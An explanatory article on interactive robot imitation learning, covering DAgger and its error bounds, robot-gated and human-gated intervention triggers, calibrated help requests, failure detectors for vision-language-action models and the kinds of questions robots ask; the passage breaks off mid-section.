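# Robots That Ask Questions and Robots That Wait for Correction

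## Who decides when the human helps

Interactive robot learning is a group of methods for training a robot while a person is available to show it what to do, correct it, or approve its next action. It is a form of imitation learning, in which a robot gets its behaviour from a person's input rather than from hand-written instructions or long trial and error. The methods differ most in who decides when the person should step in.

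*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a paper on when a robot should ask for help, uses a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a ring and thread it onto an upright peg. The ring starts in a random position, the peg's position is fixed, and a person can steer the arm from a keyboard. An attempt may last at most 175 steps, each a small movement of the gripper. Closing the gripper on the ring and lowering the ring over the peg are delicate, but between those two moments the arm can stray a little without causing a problem.

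Suppose the partly trained arm starts to lower the ring slightly off-centre, so that it will catch on the side of the peg.

### Three ways to run the same attempt

In the first arrangement, the robot stops and asks for help. Its software continually estimates how unfamiliar the situation is, or how likely the attempt is to succeed. When the estimate crosses a limit, the arm halts and signals a person who is busy with something else. That person turns to the screen, works out what is wrong, lifts the ring clear, centres it and hands control back. The person is the *teacher*, which here means anyone who answers, demonstrates, corrects or approves. The signal is a *query*, which is any request for input that the robot starts, whether for a takeover, a single recommended action, a full demonstration or a choice between options. An *intervention* is the period when the teacher controls the robot.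 A *context switch* is the change of control together with the time the teacher needs to turn to the task. Researchers call these methods *robot-gated* because the robot's software picks the moment.

The arm can instead keep going while the teacher watches. If the teacher sees the ring tilt, they take the controls, straighten it and let go. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) called this arrangement *human-gated* in *HG-DAgger*. They trained a car to weave between stationary vehicles; the driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. The teacher supplies a *correction*, meaning input that changes what the robot is doing, has done or plans to do. This method relies on the teacher noticing when to step in. Kelly and colleagues rule it out wherever a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*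 (2026) deals with the more ordinary case of a distracted teacher who steps in late.

The arm can also draw its intended path on the teacher's screen before it lowers the ring, so the teacher can see in advance that the path ends off-centre. Under *approval before execution*, also called management by consent, the arm does nothing until the teacher agrees. Under a *veto window*, or management by exception, it goes ahead unless the teacher objects in time. If the teacher has left the room, the arm that needs approval keeps waiting, while the arm with a veto window lowers the ring and jams it.

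A displayed plan also gives the teacher some idea of what the robot has learned so far. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes an arm that shows two possible paths for a chair leg, one towards the table and one away from it. Seeing both, a person might infer that the arm has not yet learned where the leg goes.

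### Why copying drifts

None of this would be necessary if a robot could learn the task from recordings alone, which is how *learning from demonstration* starts. A *demonstration* is an action or sequence of actions by the teacher, stored with what the robot observed at each step. For the ring-threading task, Hoque and colleagues collected 30 demonstrations containing 2,687 pairs of observation and action, or about 90 per demonstration. A learning program then fits a *policy*, the rule by which the robot chooses an action from what it observes, to match the teacher's recorded actions as closely as possible. This copying is usually called behaviour cloning. The copied policy threaded the ring in 24 of 100 attempts, even though it was trained on extra demonstration data, roughly as much as the interactive methods in the comparison got from their teacher.

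The policy's error on any one step may be small, but it can lead to larger ones. A competent teacher brings the ring down centred, so the recordings hold few or no examples of a ring resting on the edge of the peg. If the policy lowers the ring a few millimetres to the left, the next observation lies a little outside the recordings, so the next action is a little worse, and the observation after that lies further out. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) uses the statistical term *covariate shift*, which means that the states in the training data differ from the states the robot visits under its own policy. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this as a limitation of every variant of behaviour cloning.

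*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a small drone that learned to fly through a forest from human pilots' examples. The pilots steered around trees early, so most of their examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller steered slightly less well, so it got closer to a tree than any pilot had and needed a hard turn that the data did not contain.

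More demonstrations of the same kind do not fix this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to copy a human player in the racing game Super Tux Kart. It fell off the track about as often after they added more of the player's laps. The laps were nearly all alike and showed it little about how to get back from the edge.

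Copying has problems besides drift. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked why copied policies do better when they carry out a burst of actions before looking again. Compounding error explained some of the improvement, but a bigger factor in their tests was that teachers act on memory, while most copied policies receive only the last frame or two.

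### The two bounds

The drift has a classic worst-case formula. Let T be the number of steps in the task, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the copied policy picks a different action from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Then, as Ross and colleagues state a result from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε.

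T appears twice because the robot can first slip at any of the T steps, and after that it may reach states for which it has no examples and get every remaining step wrong. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can reach 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10. If one slip did not lead to others, it would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

The quadratic growth is real, not the result of a loose bound. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. One slip in effect makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip cancels the first. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

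Now suppose that training makes the policy accurate in the states the robot itself reaches, and let ε stand for the error rate there. The bound becomes

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the teacher + uTε,

where u is a recovery constant: the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. The proof replaces the teacher with the policy one step at a time. Each replacement goes wrong with probability ε on average and then costs at most u, and there are T replacements.

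For the same numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.1u. If the teacher needs five steps to lift an off-centre ring and centre it again, u is about 5 and the bound is about 0.5. If a wrong action sends the ring off the table and out of reach, every remaining step is lost, so u can approach 100 and the bound can climb back to about 10. The guarantee is therefore much better only when the teacher could have recovered from the robot's mistake.

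Comparing 10 with 0.1u also makes the second approach look slightly better than it is, because the two error rates refer to different states. A policy that has to cope with wedged rings has more to learn than one that sees only clean approaches, so an error of 0.001 may be harder to reach. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) raise this objection in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, and found in simulation that the second approach's advantage fades once the policy model is expressive enough.

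### The DAgger loop

The states a robot reaches depend on its policy, so nobody can know which states to train on until the policy exists. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gets around this by repeatedly running the current policy, adding the states it reaches to the training data, and retraining.

1. The teacher performs the task. Training on the recorded pairs of state and action produces a first policy.
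2. The robot runs that policy and records the states it visits. In one variant a weighted coin toss at each step hands some of the actions to the teacher, less and less often as the rounds go by.
3. For every visited state, the teacher supplies the action that he or she would have taken there. This is the label.
4. The new pairs join the old ones, and a fresh policy trains on the whole collection.
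5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best on a validation test is the one to keep.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or roughly 1,000 labelled states, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. The theoretical guarantee requires more rounds, on the order of uT, and in its simplest form assumes unlimited data in each round. The guarantee is also limited by how well the best available policy imitates the teacher across all the states collected.

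*DreamVLA* (2026) compares two ways of training a simulated humanoid robot on four tasks, with 800 trajectories for each method. After three rounds of DAgger, the robot's success rates were 54, 60, 69 and 18 per cent. When it copied 800 successful runs by the expert alone, they were 0, 54, 57 and 0 per cent. Copying came fairly close to DAgger on the middle two tasks but never succeeded on the other two.

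### Newer bounds

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying a teacher can also keep the extra cost growing only linearly with the length of a run, T. The analysis considers whole runs instead of single steps. If δ is the chance that the copy departs from the teacher anywhere in a run, the extra cost is at most δT. Training with the logarithmic loss (a penalty based on the probability the policy gives to the teacher's action) makes δ shrink in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The result requires a teacher who always does the same thing in the same state, a policy class that includes the teacher's own policy, and a single rule for all time steps. Under those conditions, labels on the robot's own states bring no better guarantee without further assumptions about the policies.

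A robot arm does not fit that picture well because its actions are continuous quantities. No copy reproduces a joint angle exactly, so the chance of departing from the teacher somewhere in a run is practically 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a worse result for this setting than the classic bound. In some tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself.

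*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers two solutions that don't need a teacher on call. One is to have the policy predict and carry out short bursts of actions, which works when the system is stable without feedback. The other is to add random disturbances while the teacher demonstrates, so that the recordings include recoveries. This is a serious objection to having robots ask questions or wait for correction, since one session of demonstrations would be enough. But those recordings cover only recoveries close to the teacher's own path, and small disturbances to a good demonstration seem unlikely to produce a ring jammed halfway down the peg.

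### Which states need a label

DAgger's third step requires a lot of labeling. Hoque and colleagues gave each interactive method 10,000 steps of practice on the ring task. DAgger in its original form would require a label for every one of those steps, including those when the gripper was crossing open air.

The labels are also awkward to give. In the drone experiments, the pilot held a joystick whose commands were recorded but had no effect on the flight. Without seeing the drone respond, pilots turned too hard, so Ross and colleagues added a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would lead. Pilots also reacted late, so the researchers let them label a replay at a third of the speed. Strictly, DAgger also needs labels from situations that end in a crash, but the researchers let the pilot take over or force a landing, which meant the pilot was already deciding which states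 to leave out. They note that the guarantee still holds as long as some learnable policy can stay within the safe region.

DAgger uses labels for states the robot itself reaches, but leaves open which of those states to label. The three arrangements differ in how they select them. A robot-gated system collects labels where its own estimate of novelty or risk crosses a limit. A human-gated system collects them where the teacher chose to take over; Kelly and colleagues keep the teacher's actions only from the periods when the teacher is driving. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies this version to real two-armed folding robots to improve a *vision-language-action model*, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A system that announces its actions collects input on the plan before the robot reaches the states that would be labeled.

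Robot-gated methods borrow from *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled so that it needs fewer labels. For example, a ring might have 1,000 possible positions, ordered from dead centre outwards, and jam beyond an unknown cut-off. Finding the exact cut-off usually takes hundreds of labels if a teacher labels positions at random, but only ten if the learner always asks about the middle of the range still in doubt. Celemin and colleagues similarly describe the general aim as higher accuracy from fewer samples. A robot in the middle of a task can ask only about situations it has reached or can display, so it cannot jump to the middle of the range. Its software also has to detect when the robot is in doubt.

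Advocates of the three arrangements disagree about how much the robot learns from each human input, how safe the learning is, and how much of a burden it puts on the teacher. A robot that asks questions can request help in the states where its policy is weakest, while a watching teacher may catch errors that the software misses. Safety here means how many mistakes the robot makes during learning and whether anyone can still stop them. Depending on the arrangement, the teacher must drop other work when a query arrives, watch without a break, or read every plan before the arm moves.

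## The case for asking: how a robot decides when it needs help

A person watching the ring-threading arm can't see its training data, and the arm can move just as smoothly through a position that no demonstration covered as through one that all thirty covered. The robot's software holds the recordings and can measure how far the present situation is from them, so it is better placed than the teacher to identify where another demonstration would help. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, made this argument early. Teacher and robot perceive and represent the world differently, so a teacher who chooses the demonstrations has to guess what the robot is missing. In the paper's simulated driving task, the robot needed fewer demonstrations when it requested them itself than when the teacher chose them.

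Asking can also save the teacher's time. A human-gated robot needs someone at the screen for the whole session, and Hoque and colleagues argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that a few people cannot watch a warehouse of robot arms or a fleet of taxis that way. The watcher also has to decide when to give control back, which means guessing what the robot will do next. In principle, a robot that stops when its confidence drops doesn't need a watcher. Chernova and Veloso used this to teach several robots at once, because any robot the teacher wasn't watching would wait instead of acting on a guess.

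All of this depends on the trigger, the rule that turns measurements into a query. If it fires too rarely, the robot keeps going when it needs help, and if it fires too often, the teacher still has no free time.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous states

Chernova and Veloso called their method Confident Execution. After each action, the software runs two checks before it allows the robot to take the next one.

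One check detects unfamiliar situations. The software describes the current state as a list of numbers (in the driving task, the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in each lane) and finds the closest state in the demonstrations. If the distance between the two is more than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrated states, the robot asks for help. For example, if that average is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, and the robot would ask about a state 0.7 from its nearest neighbour.

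The other check looks for ambiguous situations, where the teacher acted differently in states that look alike to the robot's sensors. The policy here is a classifier, which picks one action from a short list and gives its choice a confidence score. Earlier systems compared that score with a single hand-picked threshold. In one of Chernova and Veloso's examples, the classifier separates two actions perfectly, yet the fixed threshold marks 28 per cent of the points as uncertain, so the robot would keep asking about things it already gets right. Where two actions overlap, a fixed threshold can be too lax, so the robot may act when it should ask.

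They therefore gave each decision boundary its own threshold. A decision boundary is the border of a region that the classifier assigns to one action. The software holds back some demonstrations, classifies them, and averages the classifier's confidence on the ones it got wrong. If it wrongly chose "left" three times, with confidence 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold for that boundary becomes 0.6. A boundary with no mistakes gets a threshold of 0.

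The distance check can catch cases that the confidence check misses, because a classifier can be most confident where it has no data. If the demonstrations form a ring, for example, many classifiers return their highest confidence for the empty middle.

When either check fails, the robot pauses and signals for help, and it keeps reading its sensors while it waits. If the teacher answers, the software attaches the answer to the latest state, which is most likely the one the teacher saw. If the surroundings change so that both checks pass, the robot resumes without an answer. This approach assumes that the robot can stop safely. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour, and the simulator froze whenever the car needed help.

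A robot of this kind can also get stuck asking for help. A teacher may go left around an obstacle in open space one time and right the next, so the data around that obstacle stay ambiguous no matter how many demonstrations the robot receives. In separate work, Chernova and Veloso dealt with this by representing such a choice explicitly in the policy.

### Predicting disagreement with the teacher

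Distances between short lists of numbers are of little use when the robot's observation is a camera image. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second neural network to judge when the robot needed help, a method they called SafeDAgger. Their driving policy turned an image of the road into a steering angle. The second network, the safety policy, received the same image and predicted whether that angle would differ from the teacher's by more than a set limit. It learned from recordings that included the teacher's angle, so it could make this prediction while driving without querying the teacher.

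When the safety policy predicts a large difference, the teacher drives, and only the images from those moments are added to the training data. Both networks are then retrained, because an improved policy makes mistakes in different places.

Zhang and Cho argue that software that cannot steer well can still predict when it will steer badly, because a yes-or-no judgement is easier to learn than steering. The network might need only to tell a crowded road from an empty one. They also trained the safety policy on separate data so that it would not share all of the driving policy's blind spots. This is plausible, but the teacher in their racing simulator was a rule-based controller with access to the simulator's full state. Unlike a human teacher, it could not be inconvenienced by the timing or length of calls for help.

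A person does. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, an earlier paper from the ThriftyDAgger group, wrote the teacher's burden as

burden = L × C + D,

where C is the number of context switches, L is the time each one takes, and D is the number of actions the teacher performs, all in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve twenty switches, so the burden is 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 against 40 for the same amount of teaching.

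SafeDAgger tends to switch control back and forth because it uses the same prediction to call the teacher and to release the teacher, and that prediction can hover around its limit. LazyDAgger keeps the rule for calling and changes the rule for releasing. While the teacher is in control, the software doesn't need a prediction because it can measure the difference between the teacher's actual action and the one the policy would have taken. LazyDAgger hands control back only when this difference falls below a limit stricter than the one for calling. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching in the same way.

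The method also adds random noise to the teacher's actions, so that the robot visits more of the states around a difficult one while the teacher can show it how to recover. On three simulated walking and running tasks, again with a program as the teacher, LazyDAgger needed on average 60 per cent fewer context switches than SafeDAgger and performed about as well as the best earlier methods. The reduction was the same on a physical robot handling fabric.

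### Novelty, risk and a budget

In ThriftyDAgger, the group stopped using predicted disagreement to decide when to call the teacher, because a large disagreement does little harm in open air, while a small one at the peg can ruin the attempt. Unfamiliarity alone is not enough either, because attempts still go wrong when the ring meets the peg, even though that moment is familiar after thirty demonstrations. ThriftyDAgger therefore calls the teacher when either of two scores is too high.

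The novelty score comes from an ensemble of several copies of the policy, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The actions the copies output differ more where data are thin than where they are plentiful. The score is the variance of these actions, averaged over the components of the movement.

The risk score is one minus the estimated chance that the policy will complete the task from the current state. Another network learns to estimate that chance from recorded steps, counting distant success slightly less than early success. It only has to separate risky states from the rest, which requires less precision than choosing actions. For example, a ring wedged against the side of the peg scored high on risk. The risk network is unreliable in states unlike those it trained on, but the novelty score should already have triggered a request for the teacher's help in those states.

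The method returns control to the robot only when the teacher's action and the policy's differ by less than the average difference on states the teacher has visited, and the risk is below the median of past scores. The teacher keeps control until both conditions hold, even if the state would no longer trigger a request for help.

The user sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, and the software uses it to set the thresholds for calling. Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the robot has visited 10,000 states. The software sorts the 10,000 novelty scores and puts the limit at the 99th percentile, which leaves 100 states above it. It then does the same with the risk scores. If the 99th percentile of risk is 0.85, the robot calls whenever its estimated chance of success drops below 15 per cent. Hoque and colleagues used this budget for the ring task, where novelty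 triggered calls at a rate of 1.15 per cent and risk at 0.79 per cent. Because the budget applies to each limit separately, a user who sets it to 0.01 should expect calls at up to about 2 per cent of time steps.

A percentile is easy to set, and the user no longer has to tune four thresholds by hand. But it doesn't account for how good the robot is. A robot asks for help in about the worst one per cent of its states whether its policy is hopeless or excellent. The percentile reflects how much time the teacher has, which may not match how much help the robot needs.

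### A cut-off tied to an error rate

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold according to the failure rate the user will accept. Their system, KnowNo, plans in natural language. For example, a person might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A large language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

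Those probabilities cannot serve as they stand, because a model that gives an option 0.6 may be right much more or much less than 60 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a cut-off by testing the probabilities on cases with known answers. It works like this:

1. Collect N scenarios and have a person mark the correct option in each. The score of a scenario is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model nearly missed it.
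2. Choose the acceptable failure rate, ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 19 scenarios and a failure rate of 0.15, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.28. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options a total of 0.17. The robot keeps both bowls and asks which one the person means. If the instruction had mentioned plastic and that option had received 0.90, the robot would have kept only the plastic bowl and gone ahead without asking.

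The guarantee follows from counting. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions, so the chance that it is no higher than q is at least 17 in 20. In that case the correct option remains, and the teacher can pick it if there are others. The 17 in 20 is an average over new scenarios and over all the sets of 19 labelled scenarios that someone might have collected, so keeping to it exactly would require a fresh labelled set for every new scenario. Ren and colleagues wanted to reuse one labelled set, so they used 400 scenarios and a stricter internal target to be 99 per cent confident that the guarantee held for that set. Labelling took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. For a plan with several steps, they scored it by the lowest confidence given to any of its correct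 steps and applied the same cut-off at every step.

The guarantee does not require a good model, but a weaker model makes the robot ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 had an odd bias towards options D and E and still met the 85 per cent target, but the robot would have needed help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent using Google's PaLM 2.

The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time, just above its target, but the robot finished the task only 76 per cent of the time because the arm could not always carry out the chosen step. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has recognised the objects correctly and that the teacher answers accurately. KnowNo can also ask for help often. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it knew only in part, with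 a target of 75 per cent, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Many of the questions were unavoidable because the task was ambiguous by design, but a teacher interrupted this often can do little else.

### Learning where a person would step in

Confidence, novelty and calibrated probabilities all measure uncertainty, but Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that a robot's uncertainty often doesn't match its need for help. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front turns suddenly and the teacher judges that the learner needs help, but the variance stays low and the learner doesn't ask. In another, a more practised policy handles a curve correctly, but the variance still triggers a request for help. They also argue that a fixed threshold keeps triggering requests after the policy has mastered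 a situation.

An alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), uses the teacher's own interventions to learn when the robot should ask for help. For the first two runs, the teacher watches and steps in, as in a human-gated system. A network then learns to score actions in each state. For states in which the teacher took over, the target is −1 for the teacher's action and +1 for the policy's action if the two differ by more than a limit. A further training term spreads these scores backwards in time, so that states that tend to lead to a mistake also score high and the robot can ask early. From then on, the robot asks for help when its intended action scores in the top 5 per cent across the states it has visited.

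Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the teacher's attention in a driving simulator. AIM's policy completed 82 per cent of test drives on its own, close to the teacher's 84 per cent. ThriftyDAgger reached 58 per cent, and EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help based on variance, reached 60 per cent. The human-gated HG-DAgger reached 61 per cent, though with less practice, because every step the teacher watched counted against its allowance. In a small grid world with doors to open, AIM reached 63 per cent with about 400 teacher steps, and ThriftyDAgger reached 42 per cent with 2,000. On a straight road with a few traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger also asked on clear stretches. Without the backward spreading, AIM's success in the driving test fell to 57 per cent.

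These differences are large, but no person took part. The teacher was a neural network, and in the opening runs it stepped in whenever its action and the learner's differed by more than a set limit. AIM therefore learned to predict disagreement between two actions, much as SafeDAgger does, but it also looks ahead, which is useful. It is not known whether AIM could learn the less regular judgement of a human driver. The threshold also depends on a hand-set number. It is a percentile of past scores, as in ThriftyDAgger, so one stored state in twenty lies above it however good the policy gets. Calls can become rarer only if new states score lower than stored ones or each takeover ends sooner.

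### Failure detectors for large robot models

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which attempt tasks that nobody demonstrated to them. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on tasks the models were trained on and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones. For these robots, novelty is a poor trigger for asking for help, because a general-purpose robot meets new situations all the time and copes with many of them. Running an ensemble of very large models at every step would also be slow.

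The trigger that needs the least extra computation would be the model's own probabilities for the actions it produces. *SAFE* tested four versions of this, measuring the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. On new tasks the four averaged between 54 and 62 per cent. The paper's own detector, also called SAFE, uses the model's internal features, the long lists of numbers that the network computes just before it produces an action. Failed runs of quite different tasks have similar features. A small network of one or two layers learns to recognise them from runs that a person has marked as successes or failures. It averaged 78 per cent on new tasks, compared with 74 for the best competing method. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond.

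The detector's threshold also comes from conformal prediction, but its guarantee differs from KnowNo's. The threshold is calibrated only on successful runs, and the guarantee limits how many of those runs will set off a false alarm. It doesn't limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Several papers have built on this design. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains a detector to find the moment a run starts to fail. It uses active learning to choose which runs a person should label, so the robot's questions now help train its own detector. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses detectors that become miscalibrated when the scene or the wording of instructions changes. It keeps the basic detector and changes the training and calibration data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure. It measures how far the model's features differ from those in the training data, and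 whether successive plans agree where they overlap.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

A detector can be accurate and still not help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved simulated robot runs at regular points. They restarted the runs from each point and compared what happened if the robot carried on, followed a short recovery script, or stopped and reset the scene. They assumed that the penalty for a reset is ten times that for a typical successful run.

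For one of the two models, about 137 of every 1,000 runs fail. Each failed run continues to the time limit, wasting 0.23 times as long as a reset takes. A detector that caught every failure at the first step would save the time of about 31 resets. Each false alarm throws away a good run and requires a reset and a new attempt, which together take about as long as 1.3 resets. About 24 false alarms would therefore cancel the whole saving, and that is only 2.8 per cent of the 863 runs that would have succeeded. Across both models, the break-even false-alarm rate for such a detector was between 2.0 and 3.3 per cent. A SAFE-style detector set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent had a rate of 26.5 per cent on held-out data.

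Alarms also tended to come late. Each monitor fired after the last point at which the policy had a good chance of recovering by itself in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible.

These figures do not carry over directly to a robot that calls a person. A teacher who gets a false alarm can glance at the screen and wave the robot on, which is much less trouble than a reset. A teacher can probably also rescue more runs than a script can. With the script, 33 of one model's 66 failures contained a point from which recovery was likely, compared with 14 when the policy simply carried on, though the script made things worse for some other policies. Where the robot failed in about a third of its runs, the SAFE-style alarm sometimes gave a net benefit. Asking seems to help most when the robot is weak and the teacher is quick and skilled.

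*Body and Soul* (2026) identifies recovery as the bottleneck after an alert, and cites work by Soddy and colleagues that predicted a model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that learns when to call for help from a log of past interventions. The log includes how much each intervention helped and how well the robot was doing alone, so the robot can learn not to call when help is unlikely to change the result. In a user study with a physical robot, the method reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without holding back experts.

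### Errors the robot does not suspect

Most of these triggers fire when a number rises, such as a distance, a variance or a failure score. If the robot is wrong but the number stays low, it doesn't ask for help, and the teacher, who has been told that it is safe to do other things, is not watching. This is the main objection to relying on questions. Chernova and Veloso acknowledged from the start that their classifier sometimes chose a wrong action with high confidence, typically because it had over-generalised. *VLA-FAIL* lists modern equivalents among its limitations. It can miss a robot that confidently stops, or one that ignores its instruction, because the features and motion show no inconsistency.

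Such errors may well be common. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on. In about half of the failing instructions, the model had misread the task. For instance, when told to take the middle bowl, it took the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle one in the row. In just under a quarter, it went for the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk. However, a single annotator did the sorting, and *Body and Soul* found a wrong target in only 24 per cent of the failures it examined. Neither paper measured whether a detector would have caught these failures, but an arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong bowl gives a consistency check very little sign of an error.

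A robot's decision to ask for help doesn't have to depend on its policy's own uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger's risk score and SAFE's detector are trained on the outcomes of earlier runs, so they can flag a smooth movement that resembles past failures. This works only if the earlier runs include failures of that kind and they were labeled as failures. *VLA-FAIL* suggests adding a vision-language model that compares the scene with the instruction. That should help in the wrong-bowl case, but such a model can also be confidently wrong, which is the problem KnowNo was designed to solve.

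KnowNo allows some silent errors but limits their number. The 15 per cent in the example above includes every case in which the correct option fell below the cut-off and a single wrong one stayed above it. KnowNo is the only method described here that gives a figure for the planning mistakes the robot will make without asking. That figure holds only while new scenarios resemble the ones used for calibration, and a household or a warehouse can change a good deal in a few months.

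A robot can also avoid the problem by calling for help at fixed points in the task, whether or not it detects any uncertainty. *Assistron* (2026) shares control between a vision-language-action model and a person with a joystick. The model moves the arm towards an object, and the person takes over the gripper when the arm is about to make contact. In the ring task, this would mean a call at every grasp and every time the ring reaches the peg. The teacher would catch a confident mistake at the peg, but the number of calls would never fall as the robot improved, and the robot would not report a ring it dropped on the way.

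In Chernova and Veloso's driving test, the car that learned only by asking stopped asking while it was still occasionally clipping other cars during lane changes. They did not think better questions would be enough, so they added a way for the teacher to correct an action after the robot had taken it, which requires the teacher to be watching.

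## What a robot asks and how much an answer tells it

Most of the robots described so far ask in only one way, by stopping and letting the teacher take over. That can be slow when a yes or no would be enough. If the ring-threading arm is unsure only whether the ring may tilt on its way to the peg, it could tilt the ring and ask. A robot with a reason to ask therefore has to choose a kind of question, and then a particular question of that kind.

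### Kinds of query

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) describes label, demonstration and feature queries. In a *label query*, the robot carries out a motion and asks whether it was right. (DAgger's labels are actions instead, which are awkward to ask for with a robot arm because few people could name the motor commands for one position of its joints.) A yes gives the robot another demonstration. A no is harder to use because it applies to the whole motion, when perhaps only one moment was wrong. The robot can reduce this problem by pausing after each part to ask whether the motion has been right so far.

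In a *demonstration query*, the robot sets up a starting point, such as holding the salt high above the bowl, and asks the teacher to show it how to continue. The teacher produces the motion, so the robot has less control over what it learns. A *feature query* asks about the task in general terms, for example whether the bottle has to start upright. A feature is any measurable aspect of the task, such as speed, height or colour. Later researchers added the *preference query*, which asks the teacher to choose between two motions, and a query that asks the teacher to explain that choice.

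Cakmak and Thomaz studied the questions people ask when they are the learners. For each of four made-up tasks, such as stacking coloured circles by rules modelled on a sandwich, twelve people watched two video demonstrations, questioned the experimenter and then did the task themselves. Each person asked roughly 40 questions, of which 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent label queries and 4 per cent demonstration queries. Most were yes-or-no questions, and people often held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked. They probably requested few demonstrations partly because they could replay the videos whenever they liked, and used the objects partly because the instructions invited them to refer to those on the table.

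In a second experiment, 18 people taught Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms, to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions.

| Query | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 of 18 people | 10 of 18 people |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 of 18 people | 3 of 18 people |
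| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 of 18 people | 5 of 18 people |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not. People answered label queries fastest, but they first had to watch Simon perform the whole motion, so label and feature queries each took about 17 seconds in total. Some people did not understand a feature query until the experimenter repeated it. The study used each kind of query with only one skill, so the rankings may partly reflect the difference between pouring cereal and pouring a drink.

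A short answer can leave out a condition. One participant told Simon yes, then wrote in the questionnaire that the motion would work only with a full box of cereal. But label queries also revealed a valid pour from a direction that no participant had demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to push into that position. If such a motion is wrong, though, the robot has already spilled the cereal by the time it gets an answer.

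### Splitting the committee

To choose a particular question, a robot can compare the explanations that still fit what it has seen. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, did this with an earlier task in which Simon learned names for pairs of paper shapes. Each piece had a colour, a shape and a size, and the 24 pieces made 552 possible pairs of a top and a bottom. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle above a square, whatever the sizes and whatever the colour of the square. Simon's software considered only rules of this form, which list the properties a pair must have. It chose its questions by a method called query by committee:

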